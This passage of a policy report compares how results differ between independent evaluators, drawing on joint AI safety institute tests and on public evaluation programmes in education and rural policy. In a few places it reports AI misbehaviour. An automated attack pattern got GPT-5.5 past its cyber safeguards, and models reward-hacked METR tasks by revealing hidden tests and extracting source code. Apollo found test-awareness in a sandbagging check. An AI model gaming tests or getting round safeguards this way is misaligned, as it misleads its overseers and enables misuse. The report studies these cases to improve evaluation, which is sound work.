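Two larger joint exercises followed, and papers on both appeared in January 2026. These exercises are less useful for comparing evaluators, because a report can name nine governments even if fewer than nine teams ran the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each institute's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran tests in both exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each did so in one. Kenya and Canada contributed translation, annotation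 and analysis, but Adan and colleagues found no record that either ran a model.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise on languages, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore sent prompts in ten languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts requested help with crimes, privacy violations and similar harms, or tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. Such a repeat can reveal a problem with hosting or software versions, but not how much two evaluators' results would differ if each designed its own test.

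The exercise is more informative about scoring. A language model acting as judge marked each response as acceptable or not, and human annotators then did the same. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin Chinese. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had marked the response acceptable because of the warning. In one case, the user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need.

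For comparison, the average share of acceptable responses was 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other, a difference of 11.4 points. If one contractor used human annotators in Japanese and another used the automated judge, the difference in grading could affect the results more than the difference between the models. The judge's errors would affect the average less if they were split about evenly between too strict and too lenient, but most were too lenient.

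Human annotators didn't apply a fixed standard either. Some changed their minds when they reread the same prompt. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. From that viewpoint, a prompt about violating copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't describe an offence, because the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. An annotator in another country could correctly mark the same response differently.

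### Judging what an agent did

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the Network's work on agents. In one strand, led by Singapore, two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless requests that included a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or a chance to leak private information by mistake.

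In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, human annotators and two automated judges marked the agents' behaviour. One judge disagreed with the annotators on an average of about 23 percent of tasks, ranging from 15 to 36 percent depending on the language. The other disagreed on about 28 percent, ranging from 23 to 41 percent. Judges and annotators disagreed, for example, when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators failed the agent for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

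A buyer can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the judges' errors changed direction. In Farsi, one judge was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on sensitive information. In Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the annotators. The errors also depended on the type of task. In Farsi, the other judge's rate of disagreement with the annotators was 43.5 percent on innocent tasks and 4 percent on innocent tasks with a hidden malicious instruction. Using the same judge is therefore not enough to meet the Network's guidance that scoring should always be comparable, because a contractor who used it on a different mix of tasks could get a different bias.

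Some disagreements could be settled only by choosing a rule. For example, annotators were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some annotators marked difficult cases "not applicable", while others forced themselves to choose pass or fail. Seah and colleagues divided the number of passes by the total number of tasks, so marking a doubtful pass "not applicable" lowered the pass rate. The larger model's pass rate in English is 60 percent in the appendix on French and 57.1 percent in the appendix on Farsi, possibly because the teams treated difficult cases differently.

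### Which settings changed the result

The other strand of the agent exercise tested hacking skills. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a baseline for two open models, which they called Model E and Model F, and then varied one setting at a time. Each team varied different settings, so the results show how the settings affected scores, not how results differed between institutes. The teams used two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). The baseline allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

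| Choice | Values tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Cybench or InterCode | Model E solved about 11 percent of one and 68 percent of the other |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's InterCode score fell by 39 percent from the lowest setting to the highest; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 | Uncertainty stopped falling after about 5 |
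| Prompt | Baseline and two versions with more reasoning instructions or an example | InterCode scores fell by 1 to 6 points, with no significant effect overall |
| Tools | Without Python, or without the Bash command line | No significant effect overall, but token use rose sharply |

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Two contractors could each pick a respected public benchmark for the same skill and report scores of 11 and 68 percent for the same model, without either making a mistake. A buyer can still use the scores if both contractors test several models, because the results then show how hard each benchmark is.

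Temperature affected Model E but not Model F, probably because of two related settings. Model F's configuration excluded unlikely words before the model chose the next one, which limited how erratic it could become, while Model E's did not. A tender that fixed only the temperature for all contractors would therefore not have given the two models equivalent conditions. Seah and colleagues wrongly attribute the decline to Model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeats the error. The statistical analysis and the more detailed results both show that Model E declined, so an evaluator who read only the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

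Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit barely raised its success rate. Both models gained little beyond 1 million tokens. These results do not generalise to newer agents, which do use larger budgets productively. A limit that was generous for Model E could therefore hide much of what a newer model can do.

The tool results also depended on the generous token budget. Agents without the Python tool usually ran Python through Bash instead, but on InterCode this raised token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tight budget, the missing tool might have lowered the score considerably. Varying one setting at a time can't detect such interactions between settings, and contractors who design their own harnesses will differ in many settings at once.

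The number of attempts affects scoring as well as precision. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, succeeding in some attempts and failing in others, and Model E had mixed results on 39. Both models' scores would therefore have depended on whether the evaluator counted one success as a pass or averaged the attempts.

### How often public results disagree

Joint exercises cover only a handful of models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, so almost no published score could be compared with another party's.

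They also identified 181 cases in which at least two organisations had reported the same measure for the same model on the same benchmark. In 94 of these, or 51.9 percent, the results diverged by more than a threshold. The rule for divergence is

(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

On a test scored from 0 to 100, results of 70 and 76 count as diverging, but results of 70 and 74 do not. If an organisation reported results from several set-ups, Reuel and colleagues averaged them before comparing organisations. By this rule, the pilot's first GSM8K results diverged, with a spread of 6.5 points, but correcting them reduced the spread to 1.6 points, so they no longer did. The SQuAD 2.0 results diverged.

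The five-point threshold is the same for every test and does not account for sampling error. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks. Two evaluators using identical methods would differ by more than five points about 60 percent of the time by chance alone. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen less than 3 percent of the time. The rule can also miss important differences near the top of the scale. Scores of 93 and 97 count as agreement, although the first evaluator saw more than twice as many errors as the second.

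The figure of 51.9 percent doesn't mean that half of all evaluators use incompatible methods. Reuel and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7.2 percent, for all the pairings with more than one reporting party, but don't reconcile the two in detail. Their formal definition treats any result with more than one record as multi-party, so the larger group may include organisations that reported the same model twice. The 181 cases are closer to a buyer's situation because they involve different organisations. However, the sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since organisations choose which models and benchmarks to publish, and popular ones attract more reporters.

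Readers usually can't find out why two published results differ. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The token limit, one of the two causes of the GSM8K gap, was missing from 95.6 percent. For agent benchmarks, none of the results came with the evaluation plan and limits that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same pairing, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside evaluators supplied 16.6 percent of them on average. A contract can require these details, so contractors should be able to report many more of them than published results do.

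### Larger budgets and better harnesses

The choice of token budget matters more with recent models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes AISI tests on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. With an improvement of that size, a contractor using the larger budget would report nearly 16 completed steps where one using the smaller budget reported 10. Neither result would be the model's limit, because performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

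The harness also affects results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long task so that the model can keep track of them. An evaluator whose harness lacks this feature may conclude that the model can't finish a long attack, when it failed only because it lost track of earlier steps.

The results of safeguard tests depend just as much on the evaluator's methods. AISI's experts found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place over many turns. An evaluator that typed in the same requests without such a harness might have reported that the safeguards worked, a result that would apply to casual misuse but not to misuse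 by a determined expert.

OpenAI now asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex. This would give several contractors a common result to compare and reduce the risk that a poor harness understates a model's abilities, but it would also make an external test partly dependent on the developer's software. OpenAI has an interest in evaluators not underestimating its products' general abilities, although a higher score on dangerous capabilities may bring it more restrictions.

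Evaluators can also reach different judgments because they have different access to the model. Apollo, an external evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions. The model answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of these samples it found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. A contractor without access to the reasoning would have reported the reassuring score without knowing of this reason to doubt it.

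### When a success may not count

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can reliably complete. As in AISI's cyber tests, length is measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole in the test instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

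Both numbers came from the same model, tasks and harness. The higher number is slightly more than double the lower one, and AISI estimated that the horizon on its own set of cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. If METR's horizon grew at a similar rate, a contractor that didn't read the transcripts would have placed GPT-5.4 about five months further ahead than one that did.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more exploitation by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol sometimes used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted exploits as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded the range in which METR considers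 its test reliable.

Counting exploits as failures is sensible if the buyer wants to know what useful work a model can do. But a model that uses an exploit on a task might also have been able to complete it legitimately, so a failure under this rule doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. A regulator worried about loss of control also needs to know about the exploits themselves, which a contractor leaves out if it reports only the adjusted score.

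METR has also had to change its test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a version 1.1 with more tasks than the original of March 2025. METR also switched testing software and, as OpenAI notes, re-evaluated models under the new set-up. These repeat evaluations serve as a bridging test between the two set-ups.

### What shared logs can repair

Complete logs would let a buyer rescore a test without running the model again. The buyer could correct a parser that misread the answers, apply the same rule for counting attempts, or calculate scores with and without exploits. The buyer could also adjust for some differences in budget. Seah and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt used, then estimated the result at smaller budgets by counting only the successes that fit within them.

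If contractor A allows a model 10 million tokens and contractor B allows 50 million, the buyer can use B's logs to estimate how the model would have done with 10 million. The buyer can't use A's logs to estimate the result at 50 million, so the two results can be compared only at the smaller budget, which is more likely to understate what the model can do. The estimate is less reliable if the contractors told the model how many tokens it had, because an agent that knows its budget may plan differently.

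Other mistakes found in the logs can be corrected only with a new run. If a token limit cut off the model's reasoning, the harness lost track of the task, or the test environment blocked a necessary download, nobody can recover the answer the model would have given. In the hacking exercise, a search for error messages found possible environment problems in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, so excluding all of them could make the models look too good.

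Sharing logs doesn't resolve disagreements about what an evaluation should measure. The SQuAD 2.0 teams could have exchanged every transcript and still disagreed about whether to measure Llama's best performance or its behaviour with a simple prompt. Likewise, annotators could read the same record of an agent sending a patient's details to a doctor and reach different verdicts. The buyer has to decide what it wants to know, preferably before it sees which choice favours which model.

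The timing of a correction also matters. In the pilot, the institutes looked for a mistake because their scores differed. Singapore's correction is credible because all three teams examined the code and found a specific cause. But a contractor working alone might look for errors only until its result matched everyone else's. The institutes discussed registering methods before testing, which would make such selective corrections easier to notice.

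Evaluators whose results agree may never look for a mistake. One InterCode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file in the test environment was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this error caused four out of ten attempts at the task to fail. Every evaluator who used that version of the benchmark would have had the same fault, so finding it required reading the transcripts rather than comparing scores.

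## Public programmes that set the questions and left the methods to evaluators

Governments were buying sets of evaluations that shared questions but let evaluators choose their methods long before anyone evaluated chatbots. A ministry that funds 150 school projects may order an evaluation of each one. To rank the projects or judge whether the fund was worth the money, it has to combine reports from dozens of contractors. Four programmes in Europe and the US have tried this, giving their evaluators different amounts of freedom. Within each programme, the evaluators mostly studied different projects, so these buyers faced the same difficulty as a regulator that hires a different contractor for each AI model.

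| Programme | Who wrote the questions | Who hired the evaluators | What the programme fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rural development | The European Commission, after consulting member states | Each country or region | Common questions, with suggested criteria and indicators | Data, comparison groups and analysis |
| US Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) | The Department of Education | The organisation that received the grant | An independent impact evaluation, with shared evidence standards | Design, sample and outcome measures |
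| US community-college grants (TAACCCT) | The Department of Labor | The college or group of colleges that received the grant | An outside study of how the project ran and what happened to students | Design, comparison group, data and statistics |
| England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) | The foundation | The foundation, from a standing panel | Independent evaluation of attainment, with the data kept in an archive | Statistical model and control variables |

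### Common questions for rural Europe

The EU supports farms, conservation and rural businesses through seven-year programmes run by countries or regions. Member states must arrange independent evaluations before, during and after each programme (Bradley, Dwyer and Hill, *The Evaluation of Rural Development Policy in the EU*, 2010), and the Commission supplies common questions for all these evaluations. *Towards an Enhanced Evaluation of European Rural Development Policy*, by Dwyer, Bradley and Hill, describes the questions that the Commission issued in 2000 with suggested criteria and indicators.

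A criterion defines what counts as success, and an indicator is the quantity the evaluator measures. For example, the question might be whether investment grants raised farm incomes, with income per worker as the indicator. Suppose income per worker rises by 12 percent on farms with grants and by 9 percent on similar farms without them. An evaluator who compares incomes before and after the grants will report 12 percent, while one who subtracts the change on the other farms will report 3 percent. Both have answered the same question with the same indicator, but adding their results together or using them to rank two regions would be misleading.

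The European Commission wrote explanatory notes for the 2007–2013 programmes to help evaluators choose their methods. The notes explained the steps of answering a question, with examples, but evaluators were free to ignore them.

The common questions made the reports easier to collect and read side by side. *Synthesis of Mid-Term Evaluations of Rural Development Programmes 2007-2013* covers 92 national, regional and network programmes, and Bradley and colleagues say that the consistent approach enables synthesis at EU level. If every report has a section on farm incomes, the Commission can at least find out what each evaluator concluded about them.

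The EU allocated almost €100 billion to rural development for 2007–2013, but the European Court of Auditors (2013) found a lack of assurance that the money had been well spent. The Court judged that, despite the Commission's support, member states' monitoring and evaluation had not been reliable, consistent or relevant enough to show what the programmes had achieved.

The Court criticised monitoring and evaluation together, so poor records of what the money paid for may have contributed as much to the problems as the evaluators' methods did. It also reported before the final evaluations of that period were complete. Even so, the auditors found inconsistent results in a system that had common questions, indicators, written guidance and a central support body.

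The Commission kept the common questions for the next set of programmes. In its guidance, the European Commission (2015) listed better comparability across Europe as one of the purposes of these questions, and it used criteria to link each question to its indicators. It also distinguished common questions from programme-specific ones, so that a region could ask about its own concerns. The EU's rules for that period also cut the number of indicators. A long list takes a lot of work to fill in, and Dwyer and colleagues, reflecting on the UK's experience, wanted evaluations to be useful to the people involved without demanding disproportionate resources.

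An AI regulator could easily write a tender that sets the questions and leaves the methods to contractors. If it named "share of attack steps completed" as the common indicator, three contractors could still measure that share on three different simulated networks.

### Shared evidence standards for school projects

The US Investing in Innovation Fund, known as i3, gave larger grants to education projects with stronger prior evidence. Each grantee had to hire an independent evaluator to carry out an impact evaluation, which estimates how much difference a project made. The government judged the results by the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research. The standards accept both randomised trials and studies with well-matched comparison groups. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the groups were alike at the start and whether too many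 people dropped out.

The research company Abt gave the evaluators central technical assistance to ensure, according to Abt Global's *The National Evaluation of Investing in Innovation (i3)*, that they designed and carried out their studies well. Evaluators could choose their own methods, but they had expert help and knew what standard their work had to meet. This is close to a performance-based specification, although the standards concern the quality of each study and do not limit how far two evaluators may differ.

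*The Investing in Innovation Fund* (Boulay, Goodson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the first 67 evaluations to finish. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, 49 of them were consistent with the Clearinghouse standards and 12 found a positive impact. Nearly three-quarters of the evaluators, who had different employers and methods, therefore produced evidence that a common reviewer considered credible, which is a good result for a programme that gave them so much freedom.

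The Institute of Education Sciences' later report, *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation Through the i3 Fund* (2024), covered 148 grants. Evaluations of 39 of them, or 26 percent, found at least one positive effect on students' academic results and no negative ones. The government could use this result to judge the fund as a whole, because it showed that most projects had not demonstrated clear academic benefits.

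It's harder to use such a count to decide which projects were best. Suppose two reading programmes both raise scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but worthwhile gain. If one is tested with 200 pupils in each group and the other with 2,000, the first trial would find a statistically significant effect only about 17 percent of the time and the second about 88 percent. (Both figures assume that pupils are assigned individually and that differences between schools are ignored.) The government would probably list one programme as a success and the other as a failure even though both worked equally well. Counting AI evaluations that "found a dangerous capability" would have the same flaw if one contractor ran ten attempts per task and another ran 200.

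The choice of outcome adds to the problem, because a test that covers exactly what a reading programme taught will tend to show a larger gain than a general reading exam. Two trials, one using each kind of test, might both meet the Clearinghouse standards, because those standards mainly protect the comparison between pupils with and without the programme. The gains from the two trials would still not be in the same unit.

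The Institute of Education Sciences has released data files of the evaluations' findings, so other researchers can group them differently or apply another rule for what counts as success. But they can't fit a different model to the original pupils' scores from the findings alone.

### 216 reports on American colleges

The US Department of Labor gave evaluators more freedom in Trade Adjustment Assistance Community College and Career Training (TAACCCT), a $2 billion programme to help community colleges train people for jobs in demand. Its four rounds of grants paid for 256 projects between 2011 and 2018 (Mikelson, Eyster and colleagues, 2017, *TAACCCT Goals, Design, and Evaluation*). From the second round on, each grantee had to hire an outside evaluator.

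The department required each evaluation to examine how the project ran and to analyse either its outcomes or its impact. An outcomes study might report that 60 percent of students found work, while an impact study would also estimate how many would have found work without the project. The department encouraged evaluators to use the most rigorous design they could manage, either random assignment or a comparison group, but accepted evaluations without either.

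Over two-thirds of the planned evaluations were quasi-experimental, meaning they compared participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, without random assignment. About 17 percent would only describe outcomes or compare students before and after. Second-round applicants submitted a summary of their evaluation plan, and later grantees also had to submit a detailed plan for the department's approval. About 70 percent of third- and fourth-round grantees named a specific technique, propensity score matching, which pairs each participant with a non-participant who was about equally likely to have joined.

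Two evaluators who named this technique could still make very different comparisons. Of the 57 third-round grantees, 45 planned to draw comparison students from the same college, 32 from the same field of study and 29 from the same period. An evaluator who compared graduates of 2015 with those of 2010 would have counted part of America's recovery from recession as an effect of the college.

The average evaluation budget ranged from about $397,000 to $572,000, depending on the round. If every grantee from the second round onwards spent the average for its round, their evaluations cost about $94 million in total.

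*Community Colleges as Engines of Opportunity* is a presentation by a team that reviewed 216 final evaluations and wanted to pool the results in a meta-analysis, which combines estimates from several studies into an average. The team dropped 73 evaluations because they only described what had happened and another 77 because they lacked a rigorous comparison. It had to exclude 30 of the remaining 66 because their statistics were unclear or incomplete, which left 36, or one in six of the original reports.

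The evaluators in those last 30 evaluations had already found comparison students and done the analysis, but their reports lacked the numbers another researcher needed. Requiring a short list of statistics, such as the size of each group and the margin of error, would not have restricted anyone's choice of method, and it might have nearly doubled the usable evidence.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation that led the national evaluation of the grants with Abt, used a different selection of evaluations. Kuehn and Eyster (2020), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance Community College and Career Training (TAACCCT) Grant Program*, combined findings from 23 quasi-experimental evaluations of the third round. They report unambiguously positive effects in 13 of the 22 that studied education and 6 of the 11 that studied employment. Four found positive effects on both. Like the i3 totals, these counts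 suggest that many projects helped, but don't show which helped most.

Only 11 evaluations estimated employment effects, although finding people jobs was a central aim of the programme and 50 of the 57 third-round grantees had planned to give their evaluators employment records. A meta-analysis of the programme's evaluations by Blume, Apple-Meza and Bragg was inconclusive on employment because evaluators had limited access to labour-market data. The department had approved designs that depended on data the evaluators didn't yet have. New America, a US think tank, reports that as many as 70 percent of evaluators in the last two rounds planned a rigorous design, but far fewer carried one out because of methodological and logistical difficulties.

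The pooled results also differed depending on who pooled them. The presentation reported that participants were 91 percent more likely than comparison students to complete a programme or earn a credential, and 27 percent more likely to get a job or a wage rise. Blume and colleagues found that the odds of completing a programme rose by 63 percent and the odds of earning a credential by 80 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the two sets of figures may use different measures. If 40 percent of comparison students finished, "91 percent more likely" would mean that 76 percent of participants did. If the 91 percent also refers to odds, it would mean that 56 percent did. An AI regulator that collects results from several contractors could make an error this large if it confused odds with probabilities when comparing how much a model helps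 novices.

New America also warns that the pooled studies may not represent the rest. Colleges with good records and experienced evaluators were more likely to produce a usable report, and they may have run better projects too.

The evaluators' freedom did have benefits. They interviewed staff, employers and students, and their reports contain practical lessons that a single national test would have missed. For example, *Implementation, Outcomes, and Impact Synthesis Report* (Scott, Kuehn and colleagues, 2020) concluded from the fourth-round evaluations that career advisers appeared to help students persist with and complete their training, and that work placements could be difficult for adults who already had jobs. A college designing a new course might find these findings more useful than an average effect.

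Not everyone who worked with the evidence wanted central control. When Congress considered a bill with a central evaluation of new college grants, New America's presentation *Getting from Lucky to Good* argued that such an evaluation would be extremely hard to do well and that local evaluations would build more knowledge in the field. It suggested a compromise in which every grant would have an outside study of how it was run, but only 30 percent of grantees would get extra money to measure impact, after showing that they could do so. A buyer that followed this advice would get fewer estimates of impact but could use a larger share of them.

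### English schools and the choice of statistics

England's Education Endowment Foundation is a charity set up in 2011 with £125 million from the Department for Education. It funds promising school programmes and directly hires university teams and research organisations to evaluate them. It keeps the evaluators' data in an archive, so another researcher can apply one method to all the trials and see which results change.

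In *Same Difference?*, Xiao, Kasim and Higgins did this for 17 randomised trials that reported in 2014 and 2015, covering 20 main outcomes. The original evaluators had compared average test scores or gains in four trials, used ordinary regression in four, multilevel models in eight and a repeated-measures model in one. Multilevel models allow for similarities between pupils in the same school. Some evaluators adjusted only for earlier test scores, while others also included sex, age, ethnicity or free school meals. Teams tended to have a favourite method and sometimes used it on trials with quite different designs.

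Xiao and colleagues reran every trial with the same four types of model. They expressed the results as effect sizes, meaning the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. These are six of the 20 outcomes:

| Trial | Evaluators' own result | Final scores only | Ordinary regression | Multilevel, pupils within schools | Multilevel, all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
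| Mathematics Mastery Secondary | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Switch-on Reading | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Catch Up Numeracy (Catch) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Talk for Literacy | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Improving Writing Quality | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Fresh Start | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most results barely changed. For 19 of the 20 outcomes, the evaluators' own figure was within 0.08 of the multilevel result for all pupils, and the median difference was 0.04. The results matched best in large trials without serious problems, such as Mathematics Mastery, which had 5,830 pupils in 44 schools. They agreed much more closely than those in the many-analyst studies, where analysts often got a wide range of answers from one dataset. But these evaluators had much less to disagree about, because each trial had already assigned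 pupils or schools at random and given them a test, which limited how far a poor choice of model could distort the result.

Small differences between methods still matter when the effects are small. The median effect in these trials, ignoring direction, was about 0.08 or 0.09, roughly twice the median difference between methods. A funder should not choose between programmes with effects of 0.06 and 0.10 on the basis of figures from two different evaluators.

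The evaluation of Fresh Start, a literacy programme, shows how one choice of method can reverse a result. The evaluators compared pupils' gains since an earlier test and reported an effect of +0.24. Comparing only final scores would have given about −0.20, because the programme's pupils started further behind the comparison pupils and were still behind at the end. Models that adjusted for earlier scores gave +0.07 or +0.08. Fresh Start tied for fourth among the 20 outcomes when ranked by the evaluators' figures, but drops to thirteenth when the same multilevel model is used for all of them.

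The evaluators disclosed an effect of −0.19 on final scores in the text of their report, but a reader who collected only the headline result from each trial would have missed it.

Another difference came from a simple division. The multilevel model gives one effect size if the evaluator divides by the spread of scores within schools, and a smaller one if the evaluator divides by the spread across all pupils. The two are related by

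effect size for all pupils = effect size within schools × √(1 − ICC)

where ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. In one Catch Up Numeracy comparison, the ICC was 0.36, so an effect of 0.40 within schools became 0.40 × √0.64 = 0.32 for all pupils. Nothing about the pupils or the teaching had changed. If an evaluator reports the ICC, anyone can convert one figure into the other, and if the evaluator leaves it out, readers may mistake the gap for a real difference between programmes.

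Xiao and colleagues recommended that evaluators choose their outcomes and analysis in advance, use a model that reflects how the trial assigned pupils, and adjust only for earlier scores unless there is a clear reason to include more. They also recommended basing effect sizes on the spread across all pupils. Evaluators who follow these recommendations can still design the trial, but they don't choose how to express the result.

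The archive also had gaps. For Grammar for Writing, the evaluators had analysed 1,982 pupils, but Xiao and colleagues could include only 1,367. In some trials the mismatch was so large that they could not do the analysis without the original teams' help. A regulator that asks for AI test logs should therefore have someone reproduce the main result from the files before the contract ends, while the contractor still has staff who remember what they did.

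Xiao and colleagues had connections to the work they checked. The foundation paid for the re-analysis, and Kasim had co-written two of the original evaluations. But those two do not stand out from the rest, and readers can judge the differences because the re-analysis includes both the evaluators' figures and its own.

### More than the tenders differed

The English foundation's results were the easiest to compare, and the college grants produced the most evaluations that nobody could pool. This does not establish that comparability rises steadily as the buyer fixes more of the method, because no programme tried two kinds of tender on similar projects, and the four differed in many other ways.

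Some programmes are harder to evaluate than others, so even a very strict tender would have produced weaker evidence about European farming than about English reading lessons. Schools already test their pupils, and a trial can often assign them to groups at random. A community college may need employment records from a state agency that has no duty to share them. A rural programme may pay for tractors, hedgerows and village broadband in the same region, with no similar unfunded region to compare it with.

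The selection of studies also favours the English trials. Xiao and colleagues chose randomised trials, while the college review started with every available final evaluation. If the review had started with the 36 best evaluations, the college programme would have looked far more successful at producing comparable results.

The two American funds make a somewhat better comparison because grantees hired the evaluators in both. About 73 percent of the first i3 evaluations met the Clearinghouse standards, while 31 percent of the college evaluations had a rigorous comparison. Abt's assistance and the published standards probably explain some of the gap, but i3 also required every grantee to measure impact, which the Department of Labor did not. The reviewers also used different criteria, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

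After the department began to approve detailed plans in the college programme, the plans became more specific, but many evaluators still couldn't carry them out. The rounds also differed in grant size and economic conditions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of approving plans either. It does suggest that approving a method does little if the evaluator lacks the data to use it. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be to approve a plan that relies on the model's internal reasoning before the developer has agreed to give access to it.

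Timing may also have mattered. The national evaluation of the college grants began in October 2012, after the department had awarded the second round, so the people who had to combine the reports could not say what they needed before the first two rounds of colleges applied. If they had been involved from the start, they might have asked for the statistics that 30 of the better evaluations lacked.

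The effect of who hired the evaluator is harder to separate from that of other factors. The English foundation hired its own evaluators, while in the other three programmes the organisation or government responsible for the project arranged the evaluation. The Indian pollution audits showed that evaluators who depend on the party they assess can agree closely and all be wrong in its favour. None of the four programmes checked for this by having a second evaluator remeasure the same project.

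### The case against a prescriptive tender

Official advice on commissioning evaluations tends to favour a moderate amount of freedom. The UK government's *Magenta Book*, its central guidance on evaluation, contrasts tight, method-based specifications with loose, question-based ones. With a tight specification, the buyer knows what it will get, can set standards and can compare bids on price because all bidders are offering the same work. But the buyer may miss good ideas from outside experts and discourage those who like to solve problems.

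Evaluators sometimes make the stronger complaint that a prescriptive tender forces them to use an unsuitable design. The *Magenta Book* does not go that far, but the English trials show how this could happen. Talk for Literacy took place in three schools, too few to estimate well how much schools vary. The evaluators of Improving Writing Quality had so few secondary schools that they modelled secondary classes and the pupils' primary schools instead. Requiring every evaluator to use the same school-level model would have suited Mathematics Mastery, which had 44 schools, but made less sense for these two trials.

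The American college grants had a milder version of the problem. The Department of Labor never imposed a design, but it encouraged rigorous comparisons so strongly that many evaluators promised them and then couldn't deliver. New America concluded that the government should set realistic expectations and pay for training and technical help. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by demanding a randomised trial with novices from a contractor that has three months and no way to recruit them.

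This complaint is a stronger argument against prescribing how evaluations are designed than against prescribing how they are reported. Evaluators running a trial in three schools can still report final scores, earlier scores, group sizes and the ICC. If two contractors need different harnesses for two AI models, they can still save every attempt and count successes in the same way. The strongest objections to prescription in these programmes concern how evaluators collect and analyse evidence, and they give little reason to let each evaluator choose its own format for the results.

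The *Magenta Book* says that in most specifications the buyer states the questions, suggests an approach and the kinds of method that might work, and lets bidders propose something better. It also tells buyers to explain what the evidence is for, when they have to make their decisions, what data already exist and which activities are essential. A price range can help when the specification is loose, since bidders otherwise have to guess how large a study the buyer wants. Bids for the same AI evaluation could otherwise include a weekend of automated tests, a month of expert red-teaming and a year-long human trial.

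The guidance recommends asking bidders for a synthesis strategy, a plan for combining several streams of evidence into one answer. This works well when a single contractor combines, say, interviews with a survey. But if several contractors each write their own strategy, the buyer may receive clear answers that it can't combine. Someone therefore has to write one plan covering all the contracts before the contractors start work.

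One procurement rule makes it harder for a buyer to get evaluators to use a common method. According to the *Magenta Book*, the intellectual property in a bid belongs to the bidder, so a buyer can't take an idea from one proposal and suggest it to another bidder. If one firm proposes an excellent way to score partial success in a cyberattack, a regulator can hire that firm, but it can't simply tell the others to use the same scoring. To get a common method, the regulator has to write one itself beforehand or buy the rights to the winner's.

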